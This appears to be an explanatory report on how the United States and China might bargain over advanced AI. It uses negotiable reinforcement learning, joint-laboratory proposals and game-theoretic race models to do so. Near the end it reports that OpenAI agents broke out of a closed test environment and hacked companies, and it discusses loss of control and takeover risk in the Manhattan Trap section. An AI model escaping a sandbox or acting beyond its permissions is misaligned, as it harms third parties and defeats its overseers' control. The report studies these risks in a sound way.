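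*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights no longer work when the owners have different beliefs. Suppose two governments jointly own a large stock of computing power. One is 90 percent sure that AI will keep improving at its present pace until 2030, and the other is 90 percent sure that it won't. If they split the computing power evenly, each gets 50 percent. If they agree to give all of it to whichever government is right, each expects to get 90 percent on average. Both therefore prefer the bet, although their expectations add up to 180 percent and one of them will get nothing.

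Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that gave their values equal fixed weights would always split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. No other fixed weights would let both of them expect 27.

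The solution is to let the weights change. Each time the system observes something, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability which that owner had given to the observation. It then maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂]

P₁ is the probability the first owner assigned to everything the system has observed so far, and E₁[*U*₁] is the utility this owner would expect from the system's next action. The second half of the formula has the same terms for the other owner. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her interests now count nine times as much as his, and she gets the whole cake. If she won a second bet at the same odds, her interests would count 81 times as much.

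Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this pattern for some choice of starting weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) note that Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which the owners agree. Both weights then shrink by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

How much the loser gives up depends on the owners' attitudes to risk. If their utility is logarithmic, as in Forethought's model, a system with weights of nine to one divides the prize nine to one instead of giving it all to the winner. Before the outcome is known, each owner values this as much as a guaranteed 72 percent of the prize, which is still much better than an even split.

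When two governments are both optimistic about winning the race, there may be no fixed division that both would accept. Critch's result suggests a way around this problem. A contingent rule can satisfy both governments, because each expects to be proved right. But if they disagree only about who would win, they can settle the question only by racing, with the dangers the deal was meant to avoid. They would need to bet on a question that evidence could settle safely, such as how quickly AI improves or whether a particular safety method works.

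### Would the loser accept its reduced weight?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a simple program that follows the shifting-weights rule. The program moves across a grid with one goal for each of its two owners. One owner believes every move will go as planned, while the other believes the grid is slippery and each move has a 20 percent chance of going wrong.

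In one trial the grid was not slippery. The program first headed for the second owner's goal, but turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves in a row. The second owner had given such a run only a 17 percent chance (0.8 to the eighth power), so its weight relative to the first owner's had fallen to about a sixth of its original size. In another trial the grid was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first owner had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. Governments that overstate their certainty would risk losing their weight in the same way.

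The researchers also simulated what the losing owner would expect at each stage. The second owner remained hopeful until the program turned away, then its expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that an owner in this position might be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say the method could make negotiations more successful only if the parties still honour the contract after the bets are settled.

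A losing government would have little reason to do so if it could get more by leaving. It could claim that the winner had tampered with the evidence, or take a copy of the AI and build its own version. The owners can reduce this temptation by betting less. The table assumes, as in the computing example, that each owner is 90 percent sure of being right and that utility is linear.

| Rule | Share each owner expects beforehand | Share the wrong owner receives |
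|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 50% |
| 70% to the owner who is right | 66% | 30% |
| 90% to the owner who is right | 82% | 10% |
| Everything to the owner who is right | 90% | 0% |

If the loser could get a quarter of the prize by walking out, it would abide by only the first two rules. The 70 percent rule still gives both sides a better prospect than an even split. States with no court to enforce their contracts should therefore prefer modest bets, even though larger bets look better to both sides when they sign.

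The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, and a system that served only one owner would still count as Pareto-optimal. The owners would need something like Nash's rule to choose the weights, and that rule again favours the stronger owner. Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Rival governments keep much of their knowledge about AI secret, so each would have to ask why the other was so willing to bet. They might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone.

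### A joint US-China laboratory

The best-developed proposal for sharing AI between the two powers combines a joint system with separate domains. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it so that it could hire the best researchers and acquire the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The governments would also split the computing power used to run AI roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it.

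Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to a ban on advanced AI because a ban would mean giving up new medicines and faster economic growth. Building fewer missiles, by contrast, frees money for schools or hospitals. AI is also easier to share than missiles, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But a promise to share would not be enough, because either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, each country can be confident that it already has the best model.

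The design handles different values fairly well. Each government can have its own history tutor, so the two do not have to agree on Harsanyi's weights for every answer. They would still have to agree on what goes into the base model, when to release it and which dangerous abilities to remove. American researchers would also be helping to build a model that China could adapt for surveillance, and separate versions do not resolve that objection.

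An equal division gives up the gains that Critch found in betting on different forecasts, but this is probably a strength. Neither side would suddenly lose much of its share because a forecast had failed, so neither would have that reason to leave.

The more serious difficulty is that the two powers are unequal. If the equal division covered all the computing power that American and Chinese labs now have, the American share would fall from about 94 percent to 50. Under Nash's rule, the side with the better no-deal outcome would normally get more than half. Goldstein and Salib say that all a power loses by choosing peace is a chance to rule the world, but an American president who expected to win would consider that a large loss. They first argued for cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), written soon after DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning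 models. China is now about seven months behind, which makes it harder to persuade the American government to accept equal terms.

The laboratory would also make one kind of cheating easier. Its researchers would learn each other's methods, and either government could send its own people home to work on a secret project. If the shared model were good at AI research, a government could use its half of the computing power to develop a better one. A secret project built on the laboratory's work could then overtake it, even if the laboratory was the best in the world when it opened.

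Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two racing ones. That is plausible if we consider only the two governments. But their plan requires the laboratory to stay ahead of everyone else, including private companies, so it couldn't slow down for long unless the others did too. Political conditions have also become less favorable. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported in July 2026 that Washington was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI firms and Beijing was promising to retaliate. A full merger looks unachievable for now, but the governments could try a smaller version, such as a joint laboratory for safety testing, without agreeing on how to divide the most powerful models.

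Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed around what the United States might accept. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes in a coalition with its English-speaking allies and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. It could decide most questions alone but would need its partners' support on the most important ones. The members would ban advanced training outside the project, which Goldstein and Salib's plan doesn't clearly do. China could join later but would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would refuse to include it. This fits the present balance of power better than an equally shared laboratory would, but China would have to accept American control or stay out, and if it stayed out, it might race harder.

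### Who is left out

A bargain between the strongest powers gives others only what those powers choose to give them. Under Nash's rule, a country gets a share because, without a deal, it could do something that matters to the other parties. The Netherlands has such leverage because it makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that India and many poorer countries care most about who gets access to the best models and on what terms. They would have no vote on either question in a laboratory run by two countries.

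Forethought admits that the coalition it proposes would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but suspects that nothing broader is feasible. The coalition's narrow membership could matter for a long time. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government, in which case its founders would have chosen who governs everyone else.

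Leaving people out may also make the bargain worse. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people need to hold power for moral trade to work well. If one person in 10,000 is strongly committed to the correct moral view, a ruling group of 100 people chosen at random has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. Real ruling groups would be less likely to include one, since their members tend to think alike.

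Small groups are also bad at funding what Forethought calls moral public goods, which are goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how people who care somewhat about such goods, but more about their own projects, each spend on their projects, though all would be better off if everyone contributed to the shared good. If *N* parties each contribute one unit, each gives up one unit of its own project and gains *N* units of the shared good. The deal is worthwhile if each party values a unit of the shared good at least 1/*N* as much as a unit of its own project. Two governments will therefore make such a deal only if both care about the good at least half as much as about their own aims, whereas a million people would need to care only a millionth as much.

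Adding more parties also raises the risk that one of them is willing to destroy things the others value, or to threaten to do so. Weighing this risk against the benefits of adding parties, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between about 10,000 and a million. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how common very good and very destructive people are, but under almost any of those guesses, two small groups of leaders would have far fewer people than the best number.

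People and countries that take no part in the talks could still have a stake in the outcome. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI be built by companies with shareholders from around the world. That would spread the profits more widely, but mostly to people who already have money to invest. Forethought's coalition would reserve 10 percent of its shares for all countries that stop training the most advanced models. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries and half according to population. A poor country would not have to buy its shares, but it would have to give up any attempt to build its own AI of this kind.

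## The case for and against a deal in a race

The two powers could each agree to limit how powerful their AI becomes, as long as the other does the same. This would be simpler than dividing AI between them, which would not in itself make the race to build it safer. Whether such a deal is in a government's interest depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### One game with two outcomes

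Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to either government and losing it is worth nothing. A deal is worth 60 to each, because a risk-averse government values a guaranteed half of the prize at more than 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time. Any race, even by one side, ends in disaster for everyone with probability *d*, and disaster is also worth nothing. These numbers are invented for illustration.

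Breaking the deal while the rival keeps it therefore pays 90 × (1 − *d*) on average.

| What the governments do | Payoffs if *d* = 0.2 | Payoffs if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 60 each | 60 each |
| One breaks it | 72 for the one that breaks it, 8 for the other | 45 for the one that breaks it, 5 for the other |
| Both race | 40 each | 25 each |

At a 20 percent risk, a government whose rival keeps the deal gets 72 by breaking it and 60 by keeping it. If the rival races, the government gets 40 by racing too and 8 by holding back. Each government therefore races whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 40 when they could have had 60, a situation game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

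At a 50 percent risk, breaking the deal is worth only 45. Each government now prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is complying or racing, which makes this an *assurance game*. The switch between the two games comes at a risk of one in three, where 90 × (1 − *d*) equals 60.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side will cheat unless cheating brings a penalty, whereas in an assurance game each side mainly needs confidence that the other will keep the deal. The confidence needed falls as the danger, *d*, grows. When *d* is 0.4, a government should keep the deal only if it thinks the rival is at least 80 percent likely to do so. That threshold drops to 57 percent when *d* is 0.5 and to 16 percent when *d* is 0.8.

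These figures assume that disaster is no worse than defeat. If a government scores disaster at −100, the assurance game begins at a risk of about 16 percent. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. On an estimate like that, the two governments could be in either game, depending on how far above 10 percent the risk is and how much worse than defeat they consider extinction.

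### Three models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two games in a more general model. They wrote it for RAND, the research organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Two countries choose at the same moment between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which stands for risks such as war, misuse and loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

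(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, and the right side is the harm it brings on itself. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.1 (the author's figures). The gain is then 0.4 × 80 = 32, so a country benefits from accelerating alone as long as the shared harm is below 32. If the harm is greater, the countries are in an assurance game. Making second place more comfortable lowers this threshold, which has a similar effect to making the race more frightening. If *B* rises to 60, the threshold falls from 32 to 16.

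A real race lasts for years, so Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the deal, which leaves a cheater with only one round's head start. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and ordinary AI earns the same profits at either pace, their formula lowers the threshold in the author's example from 32 to 3.2. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls only to 16. A deal is much easier to sustain when AGI is many rounds away and each side notices a breach quickly.

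The model assumes that the two countries are identical and agree on every number in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country leads. Each country either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the case in which the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. The calculations are this report's own.

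| Balance between the two | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | *C* above 8.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice | *C* below 1.0 | *C* from 1.0 to 3.7: the leader pauses and the laggard races | *C* above 3.7 |

For evenly matched countries, a mutual pause becomes possible once the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. That condition is easily met if catastrophe means extinction. But "pausing" in this model means racing carefully rather than stopping. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, the leader keeps its 90 percent chance of winning. The model therefore gives a leader good reasons to slow down but fewer to give up superintelligence altogether, because then it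 could not win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, so a moratorium may be closer than critics think. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Most of this evidence is about researchers and the public, but the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model depends on how each country's decision-makers see the danger, and President Trump has so far refused to slow down.

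Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a much bleaker result by starting after the race has begun. In Tan's example, AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, and deploying it costs 10. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and if it is not, each side loses 500. A country that goes first expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while one that lets its rival go first expects −100. Going first is therefore better, even though it means an expected loss. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region".

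If the disaster costs 1,000 instead of 500, both results fall by 100 and going first is still better by 70, because the danger is the same for both choices. Tan concludes that greater danger would not deter anyone, and that a limited AI accident would not work as a warning unless governments responded by changing the rewards. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, an accident could make a deal possible if it convinced both countries that *c* was above the threshold.

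The danger cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy its AI anyway, with the same risk. It also cancels out in the small game, where racing yields five times as much as holding back at any level of *d* if the other side races. Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys, which is worth 0 in the example and so is better for both than −30. The model convincingly explains why neither country would leave a race on its own, but it does not show that they couldn't leave together.

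Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work, since it leaves the rewards unchanged, and suggests sharing the prize instead. In Tan's example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 48 percent to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A promise of 10 percent, which provides much of the benefit of insurance in Forethought's model, would hardly slow this race, because Tan's countries are risk-neutral and so care far less than Forethought's about avoiding total defeat.

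### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, then argue that those assumptions imply racing is a bad idea.

The case for racing depends on two premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. If it didn't, coming second would be tolerable. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If China did not understand it, the United States would not need to worry about China racing.

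But a rival that accepts both premises has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, by force if necessary. Washington could avoid this danger by keeping the project secret, but the data centres are probably too large to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it might win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution. Spying makes the problem worse, because the United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the research, and Beijing has more reason to attack if they can't.

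The premises also make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one side a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Researchers would then have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

An American victory could undermine the democracy that Washington entered the race to protect. Whoever controlled an AI stronger than every foreign army would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and the American army, so a few officials or executives could end up with power that nobody could take away.

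Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. In one of their examples, Washington sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race. Even an imperfect deal could therefore make restraint the better choice, by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that governments should tolerate more uncertainty about the other side's compliance the worse a race would be.

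The argument that a race would be worse for both countries than mutual restraint is persuasive, but a race is also worse for both in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each country must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone after its rival has stopped. A country racing alone would have more time to work on safety, so it would be less likely to lose control. Katzke and Futerman think "non-negligible" dangers are enough to make both governments prefer restraint. In the small game, even a 20 percent risk of disaster is not enough unless the governments consider disaster much worse than defeat. The danger to democracy may also do little to deter a leader who expects to hold the new power, or a party that already rules alone.

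Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion while rejecting the first premise. They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they think the prize is smaller than advocates of racing believe. They also expect a race to raise the risk of nuclear war and make safety research less effective. Together, the two arguments pose a problem for supporters of racing, because the prospect of a decisive victory makes the race more worth winning but also more dangerous.

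### The argument for winning first

Supporters of racing reply that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage. He argued that it could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. Anthropic expects that stricter controls on chips and on distillation could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks safety talks with China would go best if America had a large lead.

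Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, but its worry about a close race is reasonable. The plan's weakness is that it relies on doubtful assumptions about what happens next. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. In Forethought's model, an American government that expected a 95 percent chance of winning would demand most of the prize. A larger lead could therefore allow more time for safety work but make it harder to agree on terms.

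Anthropic wants more than a lead. Three weeks after publishing its paper, it became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined more than a thousand AI company employees in asking Washington to support work on tools for slowing down. They asked for the option to slow down later, not a pause now, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

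**What the leader would give up.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that America would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Washinmura's *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) reported that American officials had a similar worry about Anthropic's proposal.

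That is a good objection to stopping alone, but most people who want a pause want both countries to stop. Milder safety rules would reduce the leader's advantage very little, even if it adopted them alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, estimated that the rules then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China, which some opponents of those rules supported, could reduce the advantage to about twofold.

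The leader could lose more from a mutual limit. If the United States and China both had to stop at the same level of AI ability, China could catch up and the American lead would disappear. A deal that froze each country where it stood would preserve the lead, but China would have less reason to sign it.

**The value of victory by the better-governed side.** In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and says that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to obey. Anthropic fears that AI could do their work and remove this limit on repression. Someone who shares this fear might accept a considerable risk of disaster to make sure a democracy wins. In the small game, if victory is worth 150 instead of 100, breaking the deal is the better choice as long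 as the risk of disaster is below 56 percent.

During the Cold War, some Americans expressed a similar preference with the slogan "Better dead than Red". Both governments can think this way. Tan shows that a country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, a country that gives its own AI an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent gains an extra 25 by going first. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 500, it would gain an extra 50. If each government believes its own AI is safer, both will therefore race harder as they become more afraid of a disaster.

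Fear of a rival's victory can also be a reason to make a deal, because a deal that works prevents that victory. Suppose each government in the small game scores its rival's victory at −100 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Keeping the deal is still better than breaking it if the rival complies, but each government must be 67 percent confident that the rival will comply, instead of 57 percent. A government that dreads its rival's victory should therefore insist on better ways to verify compliance before it rejects a deal.

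A lasting settlement might entrench an authoritarian state by giving the Chinese Communist Party the security to use AI against its own people indefinitely. Limits on more powerful AI would not stop this, because the party already uses facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control people in Xinjiang. Anthropic adds that China's exports of such technology have helped other governments suppress dissent.

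This objection is strongest against deals that would give Beijing better chips or models. A mutual limit would give Beijing nothing it could not build in a race, and would keep it from building more powerful tools of repression. Critics of the party would lose the hope that America could win the race and then force the party to change. Aschenbrenner's plan may rely on that hope, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington could overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

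**Whether the dangers are real.** Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence and questions how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People could not picture viruses before modern medicine, yet biological weapons became a real threat. They also quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

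There is now some evidence of AI escaping control on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies. This makes the problem harder to dismiss, but we cannot infer from it how likely extinction is.

In the small game, each government would do better with a deal than by racing even if the race carried no risk of disaster. Each would get 60 from a deal and 50 from racing, because a deal also insures it against losing. Without that risk, however, each would gain a lot by cheating, so the deal would depend on catching and punishing cheats. People who think the danger is small therefore have more reason to doubt that a deal would last, even if they agree that it would be worth having.

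### What the leader, the laggard and other countries want

In the small game, both sides are equally likely to win. Suppose instead that the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both raced, and that the risk of disaster is 20 percent. The race is worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the laggard. The laggard would gain a lot from a deal worth 60 to each, but the leader would do slightly better by racing. The leader might accept a deal that gave it 70 and the laggard 50. It would also accept equal terms if it put the risk of disaster above 25 percent. An American government that takes the dangers seriously therefore needs fewer concessions from China.

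The laggard gains more by signing, but it may also be more tempted to cheat. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause can give it a rare chance to overtake, so in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing. Tan expects the temptation to be worst near the end. If the laggard could see that the leader was about to succeed, it might rush out an unsafe AI rather than accept defeat. Better monitoring could therefore calm the early part of a race but make the last part more dangerous, unless the loser could also count on a share of the benefits.

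China may not want to win this kind of race. Astral Codex Ten describes its strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in the best models but getting ahead in using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country with that strategy would lose little from a limit on the most powerful models, and might readily agree to one. American officials could then object that China was giving up something it had not planned to build, while keeping its advantage in everything else. Rendall and colleagues warn that believing in a race could create one, because China may feel forced to compete if America insists that China is already competing.

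Other countries would suffer from a disaster as much as the two powers, but almost none of them could win the race. Most should therefore welcome limits on safety grounds, though their economic interests differ. A deal could reduce sales for the chip industries of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But Taiwan also has a strong reason to want a deal, since Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a war over the island more likely.

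Poorer countries may benefit from the competition. Anthropic wants to avoid a future in which Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world and offer models that are slightly worse than American ones but much cheaper. It worries about the influence this would give Beijing, but many customers might welcome the lower prices. Limits on the most powerful AI need not stop this trade, so these countries could have both cheap models and a lower risk of disaster.

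The two powers would also need other countries to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must cover every country, and that the United States and China together could persuade nearly all the others to join. This is plausible while few countries have the enormous computing power needed to build the best models, but it may become less so. A 2020 survey found 72 projects to build AGI across 37 countries, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more countries become able to race, so Washington and Beijing have more power to set limits for everyone now than they are likely to have later.

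## Why a deal both sides want may still collapse

Two governments can both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach one, or reach one that does not last. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two states could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives three reasons why rational leaders might fail to do this. They may hide what they know about their own strength, be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, or want something they cannot divide.

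### Secrets and reasons to bluff

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies than Russia, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It offered compromises several times, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

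Japan might have obtained better terms by convincing Russia of its strength. But a weak Japan would also have claimed to be strong, so the Russians had no reason to believe such a claim. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more convincing, but would also have helped Russia prepare. Similarly, German leaders ignored Russian warnings in July 1914 because they expected Russia to threaten war whether or not it meant to fight.

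AI can give governments military advantages that they cannot prove without losing them. If an American model had found a way into Chinese military networks, Washington could prove this only by revealing the weakness, which China would then repair. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had broken into its systems. Both governments might then overestimate their chances and demand too much.

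Better information would help with this problem, but it does not always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939. It went to war largely because it had learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### A prize that only one side can have

Two sides may fail to reach a deal because they can't divide what they both want. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one man could hold. Similarly, only one country can be the first to build superintelligence. Fearon gives this explanation little weight, because states can usually take turns or compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues.

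Powell argues that even when nobody can divide the prize, there can be a bargain that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side on average. If they toss a coin for the prize instead, each can expect 50.

The loser of the coin toss gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it has reason to break the deal. If both sides foresee this, neither will rely on the coin. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of states being unable to keep their promises.

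### When one side expects to grow weaker

In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. To avoid being attacked while it was still relatively weak, Russia could have promised not to threaten Germany's ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing harder there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

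A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. It can lead to *preventive war*, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, the attacker fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it need not expect an invasion. He doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders at first hoped that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk a war.

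A small model, based on Fearon's and Powell's, shows when a declining state will attack. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. War permanently destroys a fraction *d* of that flow, and the winner takes the rest. Both states value next period's benefits at *δ* times the same benefits now, where *δ* is less than 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ today, but only *p*₂ from the next period onwards.

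If it attacks today, it can expect *p*₁(1 − *d*) in every period. Adding up all the periods, with later ones discounted, gives

value of attacking = *p*₁(1 − *d*) / (1 − *δ*)

If it waits, the most that its rival can give it today is the whole flow, which is 1. From the next period, the rival is stronger and needs to offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting:

value of waiting = 1 + *δp*₂(1 − *d*) / (1 − *δ*)

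Attacking is worth more than waiting if

(1 − *d*)(*p*₁ − *δp*₂) > 1 − *δ*

The next table sets *δ* at 0.9 and the chance of winning today at 50 percent, so the right side of the condition is 0.1.

| Situation | Left side of the condition | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War destroys 20%; chance of winning falls to 10% | 0.328 | 4.0 | 1.7 | Attack |
| War destroys 20%; chance of winning falls to 45% | 0.076 | 4.0 | 4.2 | Wait |
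| War destroys 90%, as a nuclear war might; chance of winning falls to 10% | 0.041 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Wait |

In the first row, a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, more than the 4 either can expect from war, yet they still fight. Even if the rising state handed over everything today, it would also have to leave the declining state a third of the flow in every later period to prevent an attack. By then, the declining state could get only 8 percent by fighting, so nothing would force the rising state to leave it more than that. A promise could prevent war only if the declining state trusted the rising state to keep leaving it a third anyway.

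These results do not depend much on who sets the terms. In the model, the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, as in Fearon's. In Powell's, the declining state makes the offers, so it can keep everything the two save by not fighting. With the numbers in the table, the declining state then attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below about 17 percent, instead of 42 percent, but all three decisions stay the same.

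The speed of the decline matters more. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent in five equal steps instead of one. The declining state never attacks, because its rival can compensate it for each small loss before the next one happens. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power make commitment problems dangerous.

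He finds such shifts behind two other causes of war that Fearon describes. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that negotiates instead gives that advantage to its rival. If war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, no division is safe once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If an attack destroys only 2 percent, slightly more than 2 points is enough. A cyberattack that does little wider damage may therefore be more tempting than a missile strike, unless the attacker expects severe retaliation.

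A concession can itself also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. American officials face a similar question when China asks for advanced chips, since chips sold to improve relations could also strengthen China's position in the next negotiation. Powell's analysis suggests that small concessions are fairly safe as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly.

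### How AI could sharpen the problem

An AI lead could change the balance of power faster than armies and economies usually do. If each period in the table lasts a year and AI causes the same shift in about a tenth of that time, the rising state has only a tenth as long to compensate its rival. The shorter periods raise *δ* to about 0.99, and the declining state now attacks even in the third row, where war destroys 90 percent of everything, because attacking is worth 5 and waiting is worth about 2.

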